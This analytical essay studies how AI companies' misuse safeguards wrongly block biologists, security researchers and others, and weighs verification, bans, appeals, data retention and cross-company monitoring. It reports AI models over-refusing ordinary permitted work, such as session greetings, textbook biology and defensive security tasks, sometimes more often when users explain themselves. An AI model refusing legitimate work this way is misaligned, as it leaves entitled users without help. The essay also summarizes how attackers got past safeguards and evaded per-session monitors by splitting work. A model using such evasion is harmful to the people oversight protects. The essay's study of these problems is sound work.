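The two figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come closer to a false-positive rate because they cover only prompts that the testers had classed as benign. They are rates per prompt, though, so at 2.2%, a biologist who sent 50 similar prompts would have about a 67% chance of at least one refusal, if the refusals were independent. Astra refused this kind of prompt more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 1.1%, even though OpenAI found Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests in general.

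None of the four figures counts accounts, so outsiders can't use them to work out how many people the safeguards wrongly affect.

A bigger problem is that the companies' definition of a false positive can leave out blocked legitimate work. Anthropic lists penetration testing and bug bounties among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block until the company has better ways to limit access to "known good actors", though it acknowledges that these activities are part of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic therefore intends the classifier to block even honest penetration testers, and a classifier with no false positives by this definition could still block the whole profession.

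The same is true of biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but also advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. To make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, Anthropic charges for biology requests even when it blocks them before the model has answered, so a virologist can be charged for a refusal that doesn't count as a mistake.

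### Blocked biologists and security workers

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes the security researcher Valentina Palmiotti, who wrote that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO that the classifiers had moved routine incident response and basic forensic work to a weaker model. Anthropic classes incident response as benign, so rerouting it seems to have been a mistake by the company's own definition.

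Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling reported that Fable 5 switched to a weaker model at the start of nearly every session, even after a message like "Hello" (The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory and files, so notes about diseases may have triggered them before Famulare asked anything.

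OpenAI's users have similar complaints. In a forum post titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virology researcher reports refusals on a personal account and says their university has no institutional account through which to apply for fuller access. The researcher was switching to other AI services as a result. If those services have weaker safeguards, the refusals drove away a legitimate user without making anyone safer.

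These complaints can't show how common the problem is, since satisfied users seldom post and outsiders can't see what the people complaining asked. Tests with fixed questions are better evidence. One of them, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it isn't a rate for typical users. The test also predates Anthropic's August update, which was meant to let this kind of question through.

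LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that a later version of Fable still refused every long, multi-step task in the company's biology tests. It usually refused work on how pathogens evolve, which is clearly dual-use, but it also refused some analysis of the human genome. LatchBio's earlier *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many of the systems refused routine work about as often as hazardous work, or more often, so their refusals did little to separate the two.

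Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured this directly. They wrote 47 sets of three requests for the same protein-design task and changed only the target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a serious pathogen to a toxin or similarly restricted target. They scored each of 19 models by

J = refusal rate on dual-use requests − refusal rate on benign requests.

The score measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones, so a model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, about 0.79, although six other models refused more requests overall. It refused only about 3% of the benign requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32%, according to Applied Scientific Intelligence's leaderboard.

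The score has its own weakness, though, because it rewards models for refusing dual-use requests that Weidener and colleagues gave a legitimate research purpose. For example, a model would lose points for helping with a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, even though such a protein could be the start of an antidote.

The results in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* are more reassuring. BioTIER is the outside test behind the 4.7% figure for Astra. Most of the 52 models tested answered almost every benign question, and the lowest score was 75%. The wrongly refused questions were mostly close to dangerous subjects. When Google strengthened the safeguards on one Gemini model, the model refused many more of the questions it was supposed to refuse, without answering fewer benign ones. So better safeguards don't always mean more wrongful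 refusals for ordinary users, at least when the harmful and benign questions differ in content, which matched requests do not. BioTIER also counts refusing dual-use questions from the general public as correct, and the general public includes any virologist whom the company hasn't verified.

BioTIER uses individual questions, while LatchBio's tests require an agent to complete whole tasks, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. A refusal at any step can end an automated run. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of a refusal, independently of the others, the agent will finish only

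0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of its runs.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a cybersecurity competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, including 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware. When students stated that they were authorized or on the defending team, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% otherwise. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same requests fell to 13.7%. The models had apparently learned to treat such explanations as tricks, so honest users who explained themselves could be more likely to be refused.

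The exact rates may not apply today because these models are old and the automatic method for identifying refusals found more of them than human readers did. The study also does not measure lost work. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have been a good start, but they report no result.

OpenAI's tests give a rough measure of the work its safeguards prevent. Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a security flaw can be used, but 92% when it had the permissions OpenAI gives verified defenders. For staged attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The model could evidently do most of this work, but the safeguards stopped it. How much this hinders a defender depends on whether another tool can do the job, which the tests don't measure.

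None of the complaints above comes from a journalist or a human-rights investigator, but the safeguards probably affect them too. Fable 5 still blocks "a large fraction" of a category of work that Anthropic considers low-risk, which includes identifying people and networks from public sources and research on the dark web. An investigator trying to find out who runs a spyware company would need to do both. Journalists and investigators may also have more reason than other users to keep quiet about what they asked.

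### What each response costs

A company can flag someone without refusing or banning them. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, apply stricter limits, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, withdraw particular capabilities or close the account. It concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". Business customers can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off everyone who uses the same app.

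| Response | What a wrongly flagged researcher may lose | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | Privacy | Partly, by deleting the records |
| Human review | Privacy, including for unpublished work | No, since someone has read it |
| Warning | Willingness to ask about legitimate subjects | Mostly |
| Weaker answer | Quality, or accuracy if the switch is hidden | Only if the researcher finds out |
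| Refusal | One answer, or a whole automated run | Usually, but not the lost time |
| Ban | The service and stored conversations | Yes, but not the lost time |
| Report to the police | Possibly their reputation or liberty | Hardly at all |

Researchers differ on whether a refusal is worse than a human review. A biologist may not mind a reviewer reading questions about a textbook, but a human-rights investigator would much rather have a refusal, because the investigator's notes may name witnesses whose safety depends on secrecy.

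Passing a request to a weaker model can do little harm. In the exam test, the weaker model Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a student whom Fable 5 passed to it would have lost little. But a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may blame a poor result on the experiment. At launch, Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's restrictions on certain work to develop advanced AI models. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff," apologized, and said it would make the restriction visible.

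More severe responses need stronger evidence and a different kind of evidence. A company can refuse to help make a virus more dangerous without judging the person who asks. Banning someone for weapons development does judge that person, and even a classifier that recognizes virology perfectly provides almost no evidence for that judgment. Before reporting someone to the police, a company should also have reason to believe that the right person was using the account and that there is something for the police to prevent or investigate. If the company in the opening example reported everyone its monitor flagged, it would give the police the names of 9,999 innocent people along with the 75 operations.

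Retrying after a block can also make a researcher look suspicious. Anthropic suggests that users edit a blocked message and try again, which is sensible advice for someone with a harmless question. But OpenAI may treat repeated attempts to get prohibited biological help as a reason to act against an account, so a scientist who rewords a refused question five times could look more suspicious than one who gives up.

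### Appeals

On its help page for Fable, Anthropic asks people whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked to use a feedback button. It also directs those doing defensive security work to a verification program that covers the weaker Opus models. Feedback may improve the classifier, but it doesn't get the researcher an answer to the blocked request.

People who lose a ChatGPT account can appeal to OpenAI, and several have described the results on its forum. One user reports losing an account over a single biology question and then losing the appeal (*My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*). A recruiter pasted in résumés from candidates for offensive security jobs, which naturally mention attacks, and lost the account for "Cyber Abuse" (*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*). The recruiter concluded from the form reply that nobody had reviewed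 the appeal, but a company can send a standard letter after a careful review. The reply in *Account Deactivated* is harder to explain, because OpenAI upheld a "warning" on an account it had closed.

In June 2026, OpenAI admitted that a bug had caused wrongful suspensions and began restoring the accounts, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. A computer science student who had lost an account at about the same time was still locked out of study notes and experiment records after others had their accounts back (*Account Suspension Appeal*).

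Reversing a ban can also be a mistake. *Doe Declaration and Exhibits A–G* (Doe, 2026), part of a lawsuit against OpenAI, describes a user whose account the company closed in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". OpenAI upheld the ban, then reversed it a day later. According to the declaration, the user kept using ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about the plaintiff. If so, restoring the account did harm, but the harassment isn't evidence that the user was building a weapon. The reviewer may have been right to reject the weapons accusation and still missed a different danger that nobody had asked them to check for.

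The Astra system card describes OpenAI's enforcement process without giving a reversal rate. Such a rate would need careful interpretation anyway. If a company banned all 10,074 flagged accounts in the opening example, everyone appealed and reviewers made no mistakes, it would reverse more than 99% of the bans. A 5% rate could mean that the bans were mostly right, that reviewers approved them without much thought, or that honest users had given up and mainly attackers appealed. To find out which, the company could ask independent experts to review a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

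### When the possible harm is a catastrophe

The companies accept that they block legitimate work. Anthropic knew that its launch settings would frustrate biologists but chose them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It argues that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting to see whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong the company's safeguards should be.

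A simple calculation shows why this argument is strong. Suppose that restrictions on dual-use biology wrongly affect 100,000 researchers a year, that each loses work worth $1,000, and that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion. All three numbers are assumptions. The restrictions cost researchers $100 million a year, so they are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than

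$100 million / $10 trillion = 1 in 100,000.

A company could reasonably believe that its safeguards achieve this. But some of the blocked researchers work on vaccines and early warning, and slowing them down could make a pandemic more likely or more deadly. Counting that as an increase in the yearly chance of the same loss, the condition becomes

reduction in risk from misuse > (cost to researchers / cost of a pandemic) + increase in risk from slower defense.

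If slower defense adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, the restrictions have to reduce the risk from misuse by at least 11 in 100,000, eleven times as much as before. Assuming a worse pandemic does little to help the company's case, because it shrinks the first term on the right but leaves the second unchanged. So whether the restrictions are justified depends mainly on whether frontier models help attackers more than they help people who defend against disease, which nobody has measured well.

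The restrictions also prevent only what an attacker couldn't do with another model. SecureBio estimates that the best closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, which refused far fewer dangerous questions in its tests. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse offers limited reassurance. Its only case involving Fable or the related Mythos models concerned copying a model's abilities, but Fable had been public for less than three months of the period covered, and the attackers in the report did plenty of damage with weaker models.

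In at least one case, stricter blocking probably improved security very little. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon got around its safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before. The main benefit was probably that the government lifted the controls and users got Fable 5 back, which may have justified the extra false alarms.

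Even where the possible harm is enormous, a company should compare a severe response with milder ones, not only with doing nothing. Suppose that a human review costs $20, that a wrongful ban costs a user $2,000, and that reviewers recognize 90% of the operations they see and clear every legitimate user. The company in the opening example has two options:

| Policy | Operations stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
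| Ban every flagged account | 75 | About $20 million |
| Review every flagged account, then ban | 67.5 on average | About $0.2 million |

Banning everyone stops 7.5 more operations than relying on review does, for an extra $19.8 million, or about $2.6 million each. That is far too much to spend on stopping most phishing operations. But an operation with a one-in-a-million chance of causing the $10 trillion pandemic has an expected cost of $10 million, so for biological weapons, banning everyone is the better choice by this calculation.

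A third option is to withhold only the dangerous kind of help from flagged accounts and leave the rest of the service open. If an operation needs that help and can't get it elsewhere, this prevents the same harm as a ban, while a researcher can still analyze data or write a paper. The company could restore full access to anyone the review clears. But the assumption about reviewers is optimistic. In the five biology cases, Anthropic's investigators had far more than $20 worth of time and still couldn't determine what the scientists intended, so some honest researchers would stay restricted as long as reviewers had only their requests and account records.

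## Verified access, stored records and sharing between companies

OpenAI and Anthropic collect some of the missing evidence through *trusted access* programs, in which they check who users are and give approved users capabilities or permissions that the public doesn't get.

### What the programs check and unlock

Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving its most capable model to a small group of organizations for cyber defense, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers of access to newer models, including Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable but has fewer safeguards. OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, has two tiers, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate program for life scientists.

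| Program | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Photo ID, plus registration details for a business; description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Also proof of real testing work | Authorized penetration tests and attack tools, for up to 75 users |
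| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | In-depth review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Identity and intended use | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Similar information, separate approval | Fewer refusals on the newest models; special cybersecurity models |
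| OpenAI, biology | Organizations | Affiliation, purpose, internal controls | Approved biology research on general models |

A user's access tier can matter more than whether they are verified. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. A special model available only through Red completed 95.0%. Blue is meant for defensive work, which this test didn't measure, but a penetration tester with only Blue access would have gained almost nothing on these requests.

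Approval also has limits. Anthropic's basic approval covers an organization's own systems and independent bug-bounty research. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval, and it may give clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed. OpenAI reduces refusals only when an approved user turns this on for a request, and it forbids users to resell or share their access.

In biology, OpenAI asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also have a way to report misconduct, name someone to watch for insider threats, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI opened its specialized life-sciences model to eligible organizations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists approved biology researchers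 among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Passing Anthropic's cybersecurity checks doesn't loosen its biology safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about virology gets the same treatment as anyone else.

Both companies continue to monitor the people they approve. Anthropic normally requires members of its cybersecurity program to let it store their data, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time.

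The programs' own pages don't list how many applicants the companies accept or refuse. In April 2026, TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding its cybersecurity program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Without the number of refusals, outsiders can't tell whether most honest applicants get in.

### What verification adds

The hospital's security trainer and a phisher may write identical requests, but only the trainer has the hospital's agreement to the exercise. Anthropic asks an in-house testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can submit a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year as evidence of real clients, which a phisher can't gain by rewording a prompt.

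Suppose 10,000 honest testers and 1,000 attackers want help with intrusions, and 60% of the testers but only 1% of the attackers get verified.

| Group | Honest testers | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Verified | 6,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Unverified | 4,000 | 990 | 19.8% |

These numbers are invented, but any program that admits honest people more often than attackers will make the verified group safer to help and the company more suspicious of everyone else. In this example, four out of five unverified users are still honest, but they now look twice as suspicious as they did before the program existed.

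The ten verified attackers could include people with real credentials, such as the extortionist who claimed to have earned bug bounties. Verification also does little to show whether a particular test is authorized, since the only confirmation is the applicant's word.

The person using an account may not be the person who passed the check. Anthropic reports that in the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The lowest tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity program currently limits such keys to seven days, which would have cut off the attacker sooner unless they could also steal the replacements. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow these keys in that tier. OpenAI requires individual members to protect their accounts with a hardware security key. These measures make theft harder, but they can't stop a member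 from lending the account to a friend. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user in the organization, so Anthropic relies on the employer to know its own staff.

In biology, relying on the employer is riskier, because the employer may have the harmful aim. A Biopreparat institute, for example, could have named an insider-threat officer, but that officer would have protected the institute's secrets. In its cybersecurity program, Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This reduces the risk from secret state programs, but it can also exclude people who defend an army hospital's network.

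### Who can't get verified

Independent security researchers can apply only for the lower tier at either company. OpenAI's lower tier keeps the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an individual can't normally get fewer refusals from the company's newest models. OpenAI's biology program doesn't accept individuals. The virologist who complained that their university had no institutional account would have to persuade the university to open one.

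Some people who seem to qualify are also rejected. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says that Anthropic's program admitted them instantly but OpenAI's rejected them, even though the identity check had succeeded. They also say that support staff had no way to escalate the case. The user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* had approved access for more than a month, lost it through a technical fault, and was found ineligible on reapplying. OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't share, and two complaints can't show how often this happens. But if nobody can review automated rejections, the company won't learn which ones were mistakes.

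Students have little professional work to show. In biology, a university can apply on their behalf, and OpenAI's approved uses include supervised scientific education. It is harder to find a suitable program for the computer security class from the earlier example, because Anthropic's Red Team Access admits only members of the testing team named in the application. The thirty students will do much of the same work during their twelve-week course, but they are not a testing team.

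People in countries that the companies don't serve can't get verified access. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries and territories, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the regions where its five biology cases arose. A virologist there might have an open publication record and civilian funding, the evidence that Koblentz would want to see, but have no program to submit it to. If that virologist buys access from a reseller instead, the company can't check any of this evidence, and the purchase itself gives it a reason to be suspicious.

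Verification can also endanger honest users. A human-rights investigator who studies a government's spyware may not want any company to hold both a passport scan and a record of that research, since someone could steal them or a court could demand them. A professional association could instead check the investigator's identity and give the AI company only a certificate under a pseudonym. The company could still connect the investigator's sessions and withdraw access after misuse. But the association would hold the name, so this moves the risk to an organization the investigator may trust more.

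### What a monitor has to remember

Most people will never join one of these programs, and the companies monitor those who do. For both groups, a monitor can combine evidence across sessions only if the company stores that evidence. It needs the text of each session, or at least a summary or a list of components, with the time and account. To connect several accounts, it also needs details such as payment records or network addresses.

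Under *zero data retention*, an arrangement common among business customers with confidential data, the provider doesn't keep the content of requests and answers. It can still screen each request as it arrives. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate every interaction individually. If a customer asked for all five components on one of Magnet's lists in separate requests, the monitor would have no record of the earlier requests to combine with the latest one.

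Anthropic took up to 24 days to notice the GTG-1002 campaign and trace the accounts, which suggests how long companies need to keep records. If Anthropic had kept the content for only a week, many records of the early activity would have been gone before anyone looked for them.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to be stored for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that may become visible only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them if, for example, an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless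 its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Keeping conversations for thirty days would have been enough for GTG-1002, but it doesn't suit every kind of monitor. Magnet never erases its marks, so the company would have to keep them after deleting the conversations. The marks are only ones and zeros, which are less intrusive than a conversation, but "produced a phishing template in March" is still a record about a customer. A customer who was promised deletion might reasonably object to it.

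### One account, more than a dozen customers

Stored records help only if the monitor knows whose they are. The reseller's account in the orthopoxvirus case mixed the work of more than a dozen unrelated customers, and combining strangers in this way can create an operation that doesn't exist. Suppose twelve customers share an account, and each has a 10% chance of needing any given component on a five-item list, independently of the others. The chance that a particular customer needs at least four components is about 0.05%. For the merged account, the chance that at least one customer needs a given component is

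1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%,

and the chance that the account collects at least four of the five is about 56%. None of the twelve has to be doing anything wrong.

The opposite error appears in the same Anthropic report. One Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 organizations to build phishing and spying tools. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator divided the work into smaller sessions. Monitoring that treated each account as a different person would have split this operator's history into 16 smaller ones.

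Accounts are therefore a poor unit for judging purpose in both cases. A monitor could look for breaks within an account, such as sudden changes of language, subject and working hours, and count components separately for each apparent user. It would make mistakes, since one person can write in two languages and two colleagues can share a project. The company can close an unauthorized reseller's account without working out which customer wanted what, but it needs to know that before it accuses anyone of building a weapon.

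### Looking for patterns without reading conversations

In December 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described Clio, Anthropic's early answer to the conflict between monitoring and privacy. Clio lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. A model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users and shows analysts only the rest. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did.

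Clio changed who had to read conversations, but it still needed access to them. Its privacy rule, which drops groups with too few accounts, also hides small operations. Nimbus Hub used only a few ChatGPT accounts, so a similar system at OpenAI might have dropped its conversations before an analyst saw them. Even with a summary such as "emails inviting officials to paid consultations", the analyst would have learned little about who was sending the emails.

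Newer systems try to flag a particular customer while keeping that customer's text away from the AI company's staff. Axios contrasted OpenAI and Anthropic in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), but the difference narrowed within weeks. The Stack reported that Anthropic's retention rule had put off business customers. In September, Anthropic announced a system that lets customers hold the records themselves.

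Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitor analyzes a moving window of recent activity and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, although Anthropic considered the model too risky to offer that way in June.

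OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also analyzes content that the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of a warning but not the text, and can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can share evidence if it appeals. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't yet check the claim that the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading them. By late November, OpenAI was telling customers on its help pages to set up the system if they used its GPT-6 Cyber model with zero data retention.

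The effect of a warning depends on who receives it. If a thief steals a bank's access key, the bank is the right recipient, because it knows which of its employees should be using the model and has reason to stop the theft. If the customer is itself a front for an operation, the operators learn from the warning that someone has noticed them. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement whether it receives a copy. Restricting the system to known organizations reduces the risk of alerting the operators, but it wouldn't remove that risk for a platform with its own users. The platform in the chikungunya case reached Claude partly through partners with zero data retention.

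Human review also becomes harder for the AI company. "Severe, biological" could describe a weapons project or a vaccine laboratory, and OpenAI can't tell which without the customer's help. An honest laboratory has a good reason to help, but its work may be confidential. A company that treats silence as evidence of guilt would pressure customers to give up the privacy that the system was built to protect.

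### Operations that use several companies' models

Even perfect records at one company cover only what its own models did. OpenAI writes in its February 2026 report that people behind malicious operations may use different AI models at different stages of their work. In its main example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The wider effort used AI models, many of them Chinese, that its staff ran on their own computers.

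OpenAI learned this only because the user returned for help with the paperwork. After refusing a request, a company normally sees nothing more of the project, whether the person gave up or went to a competitor. The chikungunya platform, for instance, sent another company's model some requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic had a record of refused requests and the competitor had a record of answered ones, so the two companies could learn more by sharing their records.

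In the cases described so far, companies have mostly shared leads and findings about particular groups, such as the technical indicators from GTG-1002. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI labs and with governments, and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. Anthropic also told other companies when it found that weapons developers were using their platforms.

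Companies share some information directly with each other and some through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI lists coordination across government and industry as one of five parts of its cybersecurity plan. The companies have not made public how often they exchange leads or how many turn out to be right.

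A shared pool of conversations would let a monitor connect more components, but the objections to it are strong. Banks and law firms told Anthropic that they couldn't easily let one more company hold their data, and pooling would give it to several. European data protection law requires a legal basis for passing on personal data and limits its use for new purposes. Under competition law, an agreement between rivals about whom to refuse can amount to an illegal boycott. In 2015 the US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protected companies from some of these legal claims when they shared technical signs of an attack and removed unrelated personal details. Those signs include a network address used in a break-in, but not a scientist's draft grant application.

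Sharing suspicions can also spread mistakes. Suppose a million people use two services, 100 of them are attackers, and each service flags 75% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. If the services make errors independently, acting only on people flagged by both would stop about 56 attackers and affect about 100 innocent users. About 36% of the people flagged by both would be attackers, compared with less than 1% of those flagged by either service alone. But both services would probably flag virologists and penetration testers for the same reason. If both flag the same 9,999 innocent people, the second flag adds no evidence, and those people could lose access to two services instead of one.

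Companies can avoid much of this by sharing a few details after an investigation, such as the payment account or server that an operation used, without sharing the conversations. The receiving company can then search its own records and reach its own conclusion before it bans anyone. This would help with an operation split between Claude and ChatGPT, but not with any part that runs on an open-weight model on someone's own computers, because no provider has records of that use.
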